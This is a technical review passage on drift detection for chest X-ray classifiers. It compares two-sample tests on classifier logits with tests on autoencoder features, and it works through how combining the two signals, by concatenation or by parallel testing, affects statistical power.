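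These shares don't translate directly into sensitivity. A small movement is easy to detect if the outputs normally vary little in that direction, and a larger one can be lost among outputs that vary a lot. The five logits turned out to vary mostly along a single line, which carried 94% of their variance in one network and 90% in the other. Badea and colleagues summarize this as an *effective rank* of 1.13 and 1.23 out of a possible 5. Their figures match the participation ratio, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes as a softer version of rank:

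$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The ratio is 5 if five components have equal variance and 1 if a single component has all of it.

Five outputs may therefore provide little more variety than one. This could hurt an MMD test in particular, because the spread along the dominant direction widens the bandwidth, which hides small shifts in the other directions. Badea and colleagues caution that the low effective rank alone does not explain the gap in alarm rates.

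### Changes that the feature test missed

The researchers also built the opposite kind of intervention, one that deliberately moves the outputs. They chose a change $d$ in the logits and computed the smallest change in the features that produces it:

$$\Delta h=W^{\mathsf T}(WW^{\mathsf T})^{+}d.$$

In the small example, a feature change of $(1,2,2)/9$, which has length $1/3$, raises the logit by 1. The inert vector $(8,-2,-2)$ is about 25 times as long but leaves the logit unchanged. A small feature change can therefore affect the outputs more than a much larger one.

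In the experiment, all five logits rose by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for every X-ray. A rise of 0.5 turns a predicted probability of 0.10 into 0.15, and a rise of 1 turns it into 0.23. A hospital that flags every patient above a fixed probability would then flag more patients.

In the two DenseNets, the feature test still did better, detecting five of these six interventions, while the logit test detected three. The result reversed in two networks with different architectures, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS. For these, the researchers fitted only the last layer to chest X-rays and kept image encoders that others had trained on everyday photographs. The logit test detected all four medium or large interventions. The feature test missed all six interventions, including those of size 1.

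| Intervention | DenseNets, feature test | DenseNets, logit test | Newer networks, feature test | Newer networks, logit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert change to the features | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Altered images | 58 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Medium or large change to the outputs | not reported separately | not reported separately | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The study does not explain why the networks differed, but the formula for $\Delta h$ suggests weight size as one possible reason. Doubling the weights in $W$ halves the feature change needed to produce the same change in the logits. A network with large weights relative to the spread of its features can therefore have outputs that move a lot while its features barely move.

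The feature test fails even though the logits are computed from the features. If the distribution of logits changes, the distribution of the full feature vector must change too, and a test with unlimited data could detect that. But this test uses only a few hundred images and 64 components, which may omit part of the relevant direction. A shift along one direction is also harder to distinguish from chance variation when there are many other directions. Reddi and colleagues demonstrated this loss of power for MMD in high dimensions. The logit test compares only five numbers, and this intervention changes all of them.

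An output-based detector cannot detect changes in the null space, and a feature test with limited data can miss changes that are obvious in the outputs. This is a reason to consider using both. However, a feature alarm does not necessarily mean worse predictions, since every inert change set off the feature test without changing the classifier's accuracy.

### From these classifiers to an autoencoder

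The algebra holds for any classifier with a linear last layer, but the alarm rates depend on the images and the networks. Computer-generated blur and rotation only approximate the effects of a new scanner or a different group of patients. Output-based tests can also miss natural shifts. On chest X-rays, Roschewitz and colleagues found that one such test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women.

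The two DenseNets were also weak on the new collection. The average probability that a patient with a given finding scored higher than one without it was 0.733 for one network and 0.714 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers had required 0.75 in advance and disclosed that they kept both networks despite the shortfall. A more accurate classifier might produce different alarm rates. The two newer networks reached 0.765 and 0.772 and gave the same result for the inert changes, so that result does not depend on a poor classifier. The researchers added these networks only after the primary analysis, so the feature test's failure on them needs to be replicated before it is considered settled.

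The main difference between Badea and colleagues' features and an autoencoder's is that theirs came from the classifier itself, whose training had already favoured information about disease. An independent encoder might reveal more, since Roschewitz and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders detected subtle shifts in patients' sex that a classifier's features missed.

The classifier's features determine its logits, but an autoencoder's features need not, because a separate network computes them from the image. They may preserve information that the classifier discarded in an early layer, before computing its 1,024 features. They may also lose a small detail that the diagnosis depends on, in which case a test on them could not detect every change in the outputs, even with unlimited data.

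## What do autoencoder features retain, and what do they lose?

An autoencoder's features keep whatever makes pixel values vary most across the training images, because the reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. Exposure, positioning and body size affect nearly every pixel of a chest X-ray. A small nodule affects very few, so leaving it out adds little to the loss, and a narrow bottleneck tends to lose it first.

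### A two-variable example

Suppose two numbers describe each X-ray. The brightness $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The contrast $s$ of one small patch is $+1$ in patients with pneumonia and $-1$ in everyone else. Half the patients have pneumonia, and brightness is independent of the disease.

A linear autoencoder with one feature has to compress the pair $(b,s)$ into a single number. If it keeps $b$, it reconstructs the image as $(b,0)$, and the average squared error is the variance of $s$, which is 1. If it keeps $s$, the average error is 100. For a feature that measures position along a line at angle $\theta$ to the brightness axis, the average error is

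$$101-(100\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)=1+99\sin^2\theta,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=0$. Training therefore keeps the brightness. The feature preserves 99% of the variance and nothing about the diagnosis.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. On centred data, the best linear autoencoder with $d$ features keeps the subspace spanned by the first $d$ principal components, a result from 1989 that Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, restate as

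$$W_{\text{enc}}=V_dC.$$

The columns of $V_d$ are the principal components, and $C$ can be any invertible matrix, so each feature may be a mixture of components. $C$ changes both the individual features and the distances between images, so two autoencoders with identical reconstructions can give different p-values in both KS and MMD tests.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that practical autoencoders, which are nonlinear, also learn the high-variance directions first and the others far more slowly. They trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy was 45% on images reduced to the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on images reduced to the lowest-variance directions, which explain only 20%. This mismatch between variance and usefulness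 for classification grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution, and it largely disappeared for images without a background. Chest X-rays probably resemble the images with cluttered backgrounds, since ribs and soft tissue fill the picture.

An autoencoder can reconstruct images well even if its features are poor for classifying them. Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders with nearly the same reconstruction error, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. On photographs from ten classes, classification accuracy using the features ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

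### Features, reconstruction error and latent parameters

A monitor can track an autoencoder's reconstruction error as well as its features. In the linear case, with perpendicular directions of unit length, each centred image $x$ splits into two parts:

$$x=V_dV_d^{\mathsf T}x+r.$$

The features $V_d^{\mathsf T}x$ give the image's position within the subspace, and the reconstruction error $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is its squared distance from the subspace. In the two-variable example, the feature is $b$ and the error is $s^2$. Suppose that a classifier predicts pneumonia whenever $s$ is positive. Three changes then have quite different effects:

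| Change in the new images | Feature | Reconstruction error | Predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness rises by 10 | Shifts | Stays at 1 | No change |
| Patch contrast doubles to $\pm2$ | No change | Rises from 1 to 4 | No change |
| Pneumonia rises from 50% to 80% of patients | No change | Stays at 1 | Shift |

The outbreak affects neither autoencoder signal, because $s^2$ is 1 in both sick and healthy patients. Real outbreaks are often easier to detect, because sicker patients are more likely to have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. This alters the whole image, so a feature test may detect the outbreak indirectly.

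Bouman and Heskes prove a general version of the result in the first row. A point in the subspace has zero reconstruction error, however far it lies from the training data. They also observe similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders. Reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable substitute for the features.

Random noise tends to do the opposite. Independent noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every pixel adds $\tau^2$ to the variance of each feature and $(D-d)\tau^2$ to the expected error, where $D$ is the number of pixels and $d$ the number of features. With 50,176 pixels and 512 features, the expected error rises by $49{,}664\,\tau^2$. A noisier scanner could therefore raise the error clearly while barely changing any feature, because the features already vary greatly between patients.

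Several detectors for data streams use only the reconstruction error, so their results are not evidence about autoencoder features. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes one by Kaminskyi and colleagues that compares new reconstruction errors with past ones using a Kolmogorov test. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes another, by Menon and colleagues, that triggers retraining when the errors of successive batches differ by more than a threshold.

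A *variational autoencoder* provides a third signal. For each feature, its encoder returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ instead of a single value, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. The loss adds a penalty for each feature,

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+v-\ln v-1\right),$$

which is zero only if $\mu=0$ and $v=1$. A feature that takes those values for every image carries no information. Training therefore tends to keep a feature only if it improves the reconstruction by more than its penalty, which makes small details even less likely to survive.

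The means respond to drift much as ordinary features do, so a rise in brightness would shift them. The variances measure how precisely an image determines each feature, and blur might increase them. But in a linear model with constant Gaussian noise, the best variances $v$ are the same for every image, so they can reveal drift only to the extent that the encoder is nonlinear.

*CheXstray* (2022) applied this approach to chest X-rays. Its developers trained a variational autoencoder on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and compared the latent parameters of new images with those of a reference sample. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) describe the successor system in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*. They replaced the autoencoder with a fixed encoder pretrained on medical images, partly because they considered variational autoencoders not expressive enough to capture the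 complexity of such images.

### Does the diagnosis survive compression?

Running a diagnostic classifier on reconstructed images gives some idea of what an autoencoder has dropped. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, did this with an autoencoder they had built to help explain classifiers' predictions. The autoencoder had a bottleneck of 4,608 numbers, and they trained it on four large chest X-ray collections. They gave three existing classifiers the original and reconstructed images, using 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and label. On average, the predicted probability of a finding fell by 0.12 after reconstruction when the finding was present and by 0.04 when it was absent.

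A fall alone doesn't prove that information was lost, because a classifier may simply be less confident on smoother images. The gap between patients with and without the finding is more informative. The mean predictions that Cohen and colleagues report give these gaps for two of the classifiers:

| Finding | JF Healthcare, originals | JF Healthcare, reconstructions | XRV-all, originals | XRV-all, reconstructions |
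|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.54 − 0.18 = 0.36 | 0.32 − 0.22 = 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The JF Healthcare classifier lost most of its ability to separate the two groups, while XRV-all kept most of it. So whether an autoencoder retains the diagnostic information depends on which details the deployed classifier uses. The researchers had examined explanations of XRV-all's predictions when they compared bottleneck sizes, and this may have favoured that classifier.

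Neither classifier had trained on reconstructions, so some of the loss may have occurred because the reconstructions looked unfamiliar. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, addressed this by training separate classifiers on original images, reconstructions and autoencoder features. They tested five autoencoders, of the kind used in image generators, on chest X-rays, skin lesions, CT scans and heart ultrasound.

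With these newer autoencoders, classifiers trained on reconstructions did about as well as those trained on originals. For skin lesions, the average accuracy across classes was 0.755 on reconstructions from Flux.2, one of the five, and 0.749 on the originals. There were exceptions, such as chest X-ray reconstructions from MedVAE, a medical autoencoder, which scored 0.205 compared with 0.263 for the originals.

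Classifiers trained directly on the features did worse than those trained on reconstructions, by 6 to 13 percentage points on chest X-rays and 18 to 28 on skin lesions. The decoder could recover the diagnostic details, so the features must have contained them, but in a form that was hard for another network to use. Fine-tuning MedVAE on each dataset made its reconstructions much more accurate, but the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the features rose only from 0.370 to 0.374.

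The study did not test drift detectors, but they may have the same difficulty. If a disease changes how features combine, KS tests on individual features can miss the change, and MMD may need many images to detect it. A modern autoencoder can therefore retain a finding whose frequency is still hard to monitor.

### Comparisons on shifted images

Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, compared several kinds of features on photographs of celebrities' faces. They created 80 shifts by restricting the training images to those with or without one of 40 attributes, such as glasses, and leaving the test images unrestricted. Each method then scored the test images, and the following figures are the probability that it ranked a shifted image above an unshifted one, where guessing gives 0.5.

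| Source of features | Isolation forest | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on the faces | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.54 | 0.80 |

An isolation forest, which flags unusual individual images, barely beat guessing with any of the features. Reconstruction error did no better, at 0.50 for the autoencoder and 0.54 for the variational autoencoder. The density-ratio method trains a small network to estimate how much more common each kind of image is in the test sample than in the training sample. This is closer to what a drift test does, because a sample can drift when ordinary images, such as faces with glasses, become more common. All four kinds of features were useful with this method.

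With density ratios, autoencoder features did slightly better than features from the face classifier, which was trained only to identify men. This supports the idea that an autoencoder can retain changes irrelevant to the classifier's task. But ImageNet features did better still, so the advantage did not depend on reconstruction. The study also measured how well images were ranked, not how sensitive an alarm would be.

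In *Unsupervised Data Drift Detection Using Convolutional Autoencoders* (2023), Bóbeda, García-González and colleagues trained an autoencoder on breast images and introduced controlled drifts. They found that measures from its reconstructions and features could detect even subtle differences. Because the drifts were artificial, this result shows that the detector can work, but not how it would compare with classifier outputs on the changes that occur in a hospital.

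A newer comparison was less favourable to autoencoders. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, trained autoencoders on street scenes and tested whether they could detect artificial rain in individual images. Across four bottleneck sizes and five scoring methods, the probability of ranking a rainy image above an ordinary one was 0.52 to 0.63. Features from ImageNet classifiers scored 0.76 to 0.99, and those from a large version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored at least 0.99. For unexpected objects on the road, the autoencoders scored 0.42 to 0.77 and the same CLIP network scored 0.88 to 0.94.

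These differences cannot be attributed to reconstruction training alone, because the autoencoders trained on only one collection of street scenes and the other networks trained on far larger and more varied data. The scores are also for single images, and a test on several hundred images could detect a much smaller average change. Still, a visible change such as rain may have little effect on autoencoder features.

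### Bottleneck size, pooling and training data

A wider bottleneck keeps more detail. Cohen and colleagues found that when the bottleneck was too narrow, the reconstructions lost small structures such as the ribs. In the two-variable example, a second feature would retain $s$ and make the outbreak detectable. But extra features that don't shift tend to lower the sensitivity of a two-sample test.

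More features don't always help. Averaged over Keser and colleagues' five scoring methods, going from 128 to 1,024 features raised the score for unexpected objects from 0.57 to 0.68 but left the score for rain at 0.58.

*Spatial pooling* of the encoder's output, such as Kore and colleagues' averaging over 16 positions, causes a further loss because the averages no longer show where anything is. If an opacity raised the same feature by the same amount in either lung, moving it from one lung to the other would leave the average unchanged.

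Pooling also makes widespread changes easier to detect and local ones harder. Suppose a feature varies between patients with standard deviation 1 at each of 16 positions, independently of the other positions. Its average over the 16 positions then has standard deviation 0.25. A lesion that raises the feature by 1.6 at one position raises the average by only 0.1, so a change of 1.6 standard deviations shrinks to 0.4. A new scanner that raises the feature by 0.4 everywhere also raises the average by 0.4, so its change grows from 0.4 standard deviations to 1.6. In practice, neighbouring positions usually vary together, so the average varies more between patients than in this example. The scanner's change then grows by less, and the lesion's becomes even harder to detect.

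The training images determine which directions count as high-variance. If the autoencoder in the two-variable example had trained on images from a single scanner, with a standard deviation in brightness of only 0.5, the variance of $b$ would be 0.25, less than that of $s$, so the feature would be $s$. A new scanner that raised the brightness by 10 would then leave the feature unchanged but increase the average reconstruction error from 0.25 to 100.25. Whether a scanner change affects the feature or the error thus depends on the training images, which is a reason to monitor both.

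For real X-rays, this makes an autoencoder's sensitivity hard to predict outside its original setting. Cohen and colleagues tuned their bottleneck for particular diseases and caution that the autoencoder may represent other diseases less well. Merkow and colleagues similarly caution that encoders trained at one hospital fit a narrow range of images.

### Contrastive, masked and sparse alternatives

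A *contrastive encoder* is trained to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images, without reconstructing any of them. It can retain a detail that covers few pixels if that detail helps to tell images apart. Its features become insensitive to whatever the alterations change. In the two-variable example, training with random changes in brightness would favour keeping $s$ and dropping $b$. The encoder could then detect the outbreak but might miss the new scanner, so the choice of alterations matters as much as the choice of network.

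A *masked autoencoder* reconstructs an image with some patches hidden, using the visible parts to predict the missing ones. This favours structure that extends across the image over independent noise in single pixels. Balestriero and LeCun show mathematically that, for linear models, masking can bring the features closer to what a classifier needs, while adding Gaussian noise to the inputs cannot. The benefit depended on the images and patch size, and most forms of masking did harm on simple handwritten digits. Features that are better for classification may not be better for detecting a noisier scanner.

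*Sparse autoencoders* learn from a network's internal activations instead of its input images. They allow only a few features to be active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to a recognizable concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained them on several layers of two image classifiers and scored each new image by how closely its sparse features matched the average for its predicted class.

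On photographs altered by blur, noise and similar effects, or taken under different conditions, the method had the best average score of the eight compared. Using intermediate layers helped on every dataset. Altered images that overlapped with ordinary ones in the last layer were often easier to separate in earlier layers. However, a nearest-neighbour method also improved when it used raw activations from those layers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using intermediate layers rather than from sparsity.

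This experiment classified individual images and did not test whether a sample had drifted. Results on a related task are also a reason for caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines classifiers built on a language model's activations and reports that those using sparse features often handled covariate shift less well than plain logistic regression.

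## How can the two signals be combined, and when does combining them lower sensitivity?

An autoencoder may keep information that a classifier discards and lose details that the classifier uses, so monitoring both is a natural choice. A monitor can join each image's classifier outputs and autoencoder features into one vector and run a single test (*concatenation*), or it can test the two separately and combine the p-values (*parallel testing*).

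Outputs and autoencoder features together contain at least as much evidence of a shift as either does alone. But a monitor often has only a few hundred images, and adding hundreds of features that have not shifted can hide a change that the outputs alone would have revealed.

### Evidence in the joint distribution

According to the *data-processing inequality*, processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, and discarding part of the data is a kind of processing. Let $o$ be an image's outputs and $\phi$ its features, with reference distribution $p$ and target distribution $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q\,\Vert\,p)$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, splits into two terms:

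$$D(q_{o,\phi}\,\Vert\,p_{o,\phi})=D(q_o\,\Vert\,p_o)+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim q}\big[D(q_{\phi\mid o}\,\Vert\,p_{\phi\mid o})\big].$$

The last term compares the features of images that have the same outputs. It cannot be negative, so the joint distribution differs at least as much as the distribution of outputs does. Swapping $o$ and $\phi$ gives the same result for features.

The joint distribution can change even when neither part does. Suppose that a feature reveals whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, and that the classifier flags half of all X-rays:

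| Kind of X-ray | Reference sample | Target sample |
|---|---|---|
| Portable, flagged | 25% | 40% |
| Portable, not flagged | 25% | 10% |
| Fixed machine, flagged | 25% | 10% |
| Fixed machine, not flagged | 25% | 40% |

In both samples, half the X-rays are portable and half are flagged, so separate tests of the feature and the output cannot detect the shift. The divergence is zero for each alone but 0.19 for the two together. This shift could occur if a hospital began reserving its portable machines for its sickest patients.

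The inequality applies to the distributions themselves, while a monitor has only samples and a particular test. Reddi and colleagues calculated what happens to MMD when two Gaussian distributions have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions and their centres lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. The divergence is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, whatever the number of dimensions. With a bandwidth close to the median distance, the squared MMD is approximately

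$$\frac{\Delta^2}{e\,\sigma^2(d+2)}.$$

Increasing the number of dimensions from 14 to 526 without moving the centres further apart makes the quantity the test estimates more than 30 times smaller. Chance variation in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so the test loses power.

### Concatenation

Concatenation takes four steps:

1. Put each output and feature on a common scale, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
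2. Join them into one vector per image. At Trillium, where Kore and colleagues used concatenation, 14 outputs and 512 autoencoder features make 526 numbers.
3. Compute a single MMD between the reference and target vectors.
4. Shuffle whole vectors between the samples to get a p-value, so that each image's outputs stay with its features.

The monitor can estimate the means and standard deviations from the pooled sample. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) shows that a permutation test remains valid if its settings depend on the pooled images but not on which sample each image came from. The same result justifies the usual median bandwidth and would let the monitor train an autoencoder on the pooled images.

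Even after standardising, the autoencoder features have much more influence than the outputs because there are more of them. The Gaussian kernel depends on the squared distance between vectors, and each standardised number adds 2 to the expected squared distance between two unrelated images. The outputs therefore supply $14/526$ of the total, or 2.7%. Without standardising, their share could be even smaller. For example, it would be 0.03% if each probability had a standard deviation of 0.1 and each feature a standard deviation of 1.

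An idealised example shows what this does to sensitivity. Suppose that one output has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean moves by 0.177. With 500 images in each sample, the difference between the sample means, divided by its standard error, is normally distributed around

$$0.177\times\sqrt{500/2}=2.80.$$

A two-sided test at level 0.05 raises an alarm when this number is beyond $\pm1.96$, which happens with probability 0.80. If we add 512 features that are independent of the output and of one another and have not shifted, a joint test that treats all directions alike sums the squares of the 513 standardised differences. Without a shift, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 513 degrees of freedom, which has mean 513 and standard deviation 32. The alarm threshold is 567. The shift in the output raises the mean by only $2.80^2=7.84$, so the power falls to about 0.08, slightly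 above the false alarm rate of 0.05.

The loss grows with the number of uninformative features:

| Uninformative features added | Power of the joint test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.08 |

With all 512 features, the monitor would need about 5,400 images in each sample, instead of 500, to get back to a power of 0.80. At 500 images, testing each of the 513 numbers separately with a Bonferroni correction would give a power of about 0.18, somewhat better than the joint test, because one large change can trigger an alarm without the other numbers diluting it.

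The calculation uses a sum of squares, not MMD, but Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, show that the two behave alike for shifts in the mean. For large $d$ and a small shift, the power of an MMD test with a wide Gaussian kernel is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{8d}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, $n$ is the number of images per sample, $\Psi$ is the shift in standard deviations, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 at level 0.05. The example's values again give 0.08. Because power depends on $n/\sqrt d$, four times as many dimensions require twice as many images.

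Ramdas and colleagues also prove that when the dimensions are independent and equally noisy, no test can guarantee better power against a shift of this size in an unknown direction. A monitor can reduce this loss only by favouring some directions over others, for example by giving extra weight to the outputs.

Correlated features can lower power further. Suppose the 512 features are 64 independent ones, each copied eight times. Fewer distinct features dilute the output, but the copies fluctuate together, so their contributions to the distance add up. By the more general version of the formula in Ramdas and colleagues, power drops to about 0.06. Removing the copies would raise it to 0.17. Autoencoder features often duplicate one another, so reducing them to a few principal components and rescaling those may help, if the components still contain the shift.

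The example concerns a change in the mean, which is the easiest kind for MMD to detect in high dimensions. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) studied the energy distance, a close relative of MMD, in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*. They proved that when it is computed with ordinary Euclidean distance, it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance as the dimension grows with the sample size fixed. They proposed a different distance that also detects changes in the distributions of small groups of variables.

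Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out what MMD can detect when the sample size and the dimension $d$ both grow. If the total number of images $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, MMD mainly detects differences in means and total variance. If $N$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$ but more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, it also detects differences in covariances. For 526 dimensions, these limits are about 23 and 12,000. The result describes growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but a monitor with 1,000 total images probably falls between the two limits.

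Such a monitor could miss a change in the shape of an output's distribution. Suppose a logit used to be $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and now follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The means and covariances of the concatenated vector could all stay the same, even though the logit's old and new cumulative distribution functions differ by up to 0.34. A KS test on that logit alone would detect the change, because with 500 images per sample it raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.09.

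### Weights and separate kernels

A simple remedy for the scaling problem is to give each block of numbers its own weight in the distance:

$$w\,\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{14}+(1-w)\,\frac{\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert^2}{512}.$$

Setting $w=\tfrac12$ makes outputs and features contribute equally to the expected squared distance. This setting is equivalent to multiplying the standardised outputs by about 6 before joining the vectors.

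But equal shares of the distance don't produce equal sensitivity. In the example with one output and 512 independent features, equal weighting adds the output's squared difference to the average of the 512 squared feature differences. That average barely varies by chance, so the test again detects the output shift nearly 80% of the time. However, a feature shift that a joint test of the features alone would detect 80% of the time raises the average by only about 0.17. This is small compared with ordinary variation in the output, so the combined test detects the feature shift just 6% of the time.

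A better compromise is to divide each block's sum of squares by its own standard deviation before adding the two. In the example, the power is then about three-quarters for the output shift and one-half for the feature shift. Real features are correlated, so their average varies more than in this example. A monitor would have to measure that variation on data without a shift.

Separate kernels let each signal have its own bandwidth too. A Gaussian kernel on the concatenated vector is already a product of two kernels,

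$$k(o,o')\times k(\phi,\phi'),$$

so it is close to 1 only when two images match in both outputs and features. Adding the kernels instead gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{sum}}=w\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{outputs}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{features}}.$$

The sum kernel avoids comparing distances in a 526-dimensional space, but it depends only on how each signal changes by itself, so it would miss the shift in portable X-rays, which the product kernel can detect. A monitor can include both kernels.

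Biggs and colleagues developed a way to combine kernels without choosing fixed weights. For each kernel, their test divides the estimated squared MMD by a measure of that kernel's typical size, which gives a value $R_k$. It then combines the values from $r$ kernels into a *soft maximum*:

$$\frac1t\log\!\left(\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}e^{tR_k}\right).$$

For a large $t$, this is close to the largest $R_k$, so one informative kernel can trigger an alarm even if the others are uninformative. The test recomputes the whole expression for every shuffle, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. The division matters because squared MMD can have very different scales under different kernels. Without the division, the test had much less power.

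In the method's theoretical guarantee, considering $r$ kernels still raises the size of shift needed by an amount that depends on $\log r$. The value of $\log r$ is 0.69 for two kernels and 1.10 for three, and it appears alongside a term of 3.0 for a 5% false alarm rate. The constants in the guarantee are unknown, so these numbers cannot be converted into a loss of power.

Biggs and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-10.1. With 2,021 images from each, the combined test detected the difference in 94% of 1,000 runs, compared with 68% for a single kernel with the median bandwidth. Combining kernels can therefore raise power substantially when the default kernel is a poor choice. But the kernels differed in shape and bandwidth and did not separate classifier outputs from features, so the experiment does not show how much a second signal adds.

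### Parallel testing

Parallel testing runs separate tests on the outputs and the features, which give p-values $p_o$ and $p_\phi$, and divides the permitted false alarm rate between the tests. With a permitted rate of 0.05 split equally, the monitor raises an alarm if either p-value is below 0.025.

In the running example, halving the level moves the output test's threshold from 1.96 to 2.24, and its power falls from 0.80 to 0.712. An uninformative feature test raises an alarm 2.5% of the time regardless. If the two tests are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is

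$$1-(1-0.712)(1-0.025)=0.72.$$

Suppose the feature test also has power 0.80 at level 0.05 against some shifts and follows the same normal model. If both signals shift, the probability of an alarm is $1-(1-0.712)^2=0.92$. If only the features shift, the probability is again 0.72, while an output test alone would raise an alarm only at its false alarm rate.

| Detector | Only the output shifts | Only the features shift | Both shift |
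|---|---|---|---|
| Output test at 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Parallel, 0.025 each | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Parallel, 0.04 for outputs and 0.01 for features | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Splitting the significance level equally between the two tests lowers sensitivity by at most 0.08 and raises it by as much as 0.67. If every shift were either output-only or feature-only, and all were equally important to detect, the equal split would detect more of them than the output test alone as long as at least 11% were feature-only. For a shift that the output test detects 80% of the time, adding the feature test raises sensitivity if the feature test alone would detect that shift at least 41% of the time at level 0.05. Below 41%, combining the tests lowers sensitivity, because the stricter threshold for the output test loses more detections than the feature test adds.

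These figures treat the feature test as a single test of known power. In practice, if only one of the 512 features has shifted, the other 511 can mask that shift within the feature test, just as the features masked a shift in the output in the concatenated vector. The advantage of parallel testing is that the features affect the output test only through its threshold.

How a monitor divides the significance level among its tests can strongly favour one signal. Roschewitz and colleagues apply one Bonferroni correction across their KS tests on the outputs and their single MMD test on the features. With 14 outputs, each of the 15 tests would have a threshold of 0.0033. This barely affects the output tests, since 14 tests on their own would already have a threshold of 0.0036. But the power of a feature test could fall from 0.80 at level 0.05 to about 0.45. To weight the signals equally, a monitor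 could assign 0.025 to the feature test and divide the other 0.025 among the 14 outputs. The permutation test also needs at least 300 shuffles before its p-value can fall below 0.0033.

### Tests that are not independent

Outputs and features come from the same images, so their p-values are usually related, which can make the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. If the two tests always give the same p-value, a threshold of 0.025 for each produces false alarms only 2.5% of the time, and the power in the example is 0.71. If the tests are known to be identical, raising the threshold to 0.05 restores the power to 0.80. When the tests are independent, the exact threshold is 0.0253, so the Bonferroni correction loses almost no power.

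Rabanser and colleagues used Bonferroni because most less conservative methods rely on assumptions about dependence. *Fisher's method* is an example. It combines the p-values into

$$X=-2\,(\ln p_o+\ln p_\phi),$$

and for independent tests without a shift, $X$ follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 0.04 are not low enough for a Bonferroni alarm, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.012. That is reasonable if the tests supply separate evidence. If they always give the same p-value, however, Fisher's method counts the evidence twice and raises false alarms 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

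Shared permutations solve this problem without an assumption about dependence. The monitor shuffles whole images between the two samples and recalculates both test statistics after each shuffle. For the original grouping and for each shuffle, it converts each statistic to a p-value by ranking it among that statistic's values from all the shuffles, then takes the smaller p-value. Comparing the original minimum with those from the shuffles shows how often a minimum that small occurs by chance. Each image's outputs and features move together, so the shuffled results reproduce the dependence between the tests. The same procedure can calibrate Fisher's $X$.

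*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) develops a similar method for several MMD tests. Each kernel has a weight, the test raises an alarm if any kernel exceeds its own threshold, and a second set of shuffles sets those thresholds so that the overall false alarm rate stays within the limit. In the CIFAR comparison by Biggs and colleagues, this method detected the difference 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the single median kernel and 94% for the soft maximum.

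*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) uses the covariance between MMD estimates directly. If $m$ is the vector of estimates and $S$ their estimated covariance without a shift, the combined statistic is

$$m^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}m.$$

When two estimates usually rise and fall together, the statistic counts their shared movement only once. It can also become large if one rises without the other, which may help when outputs and features normally agree.

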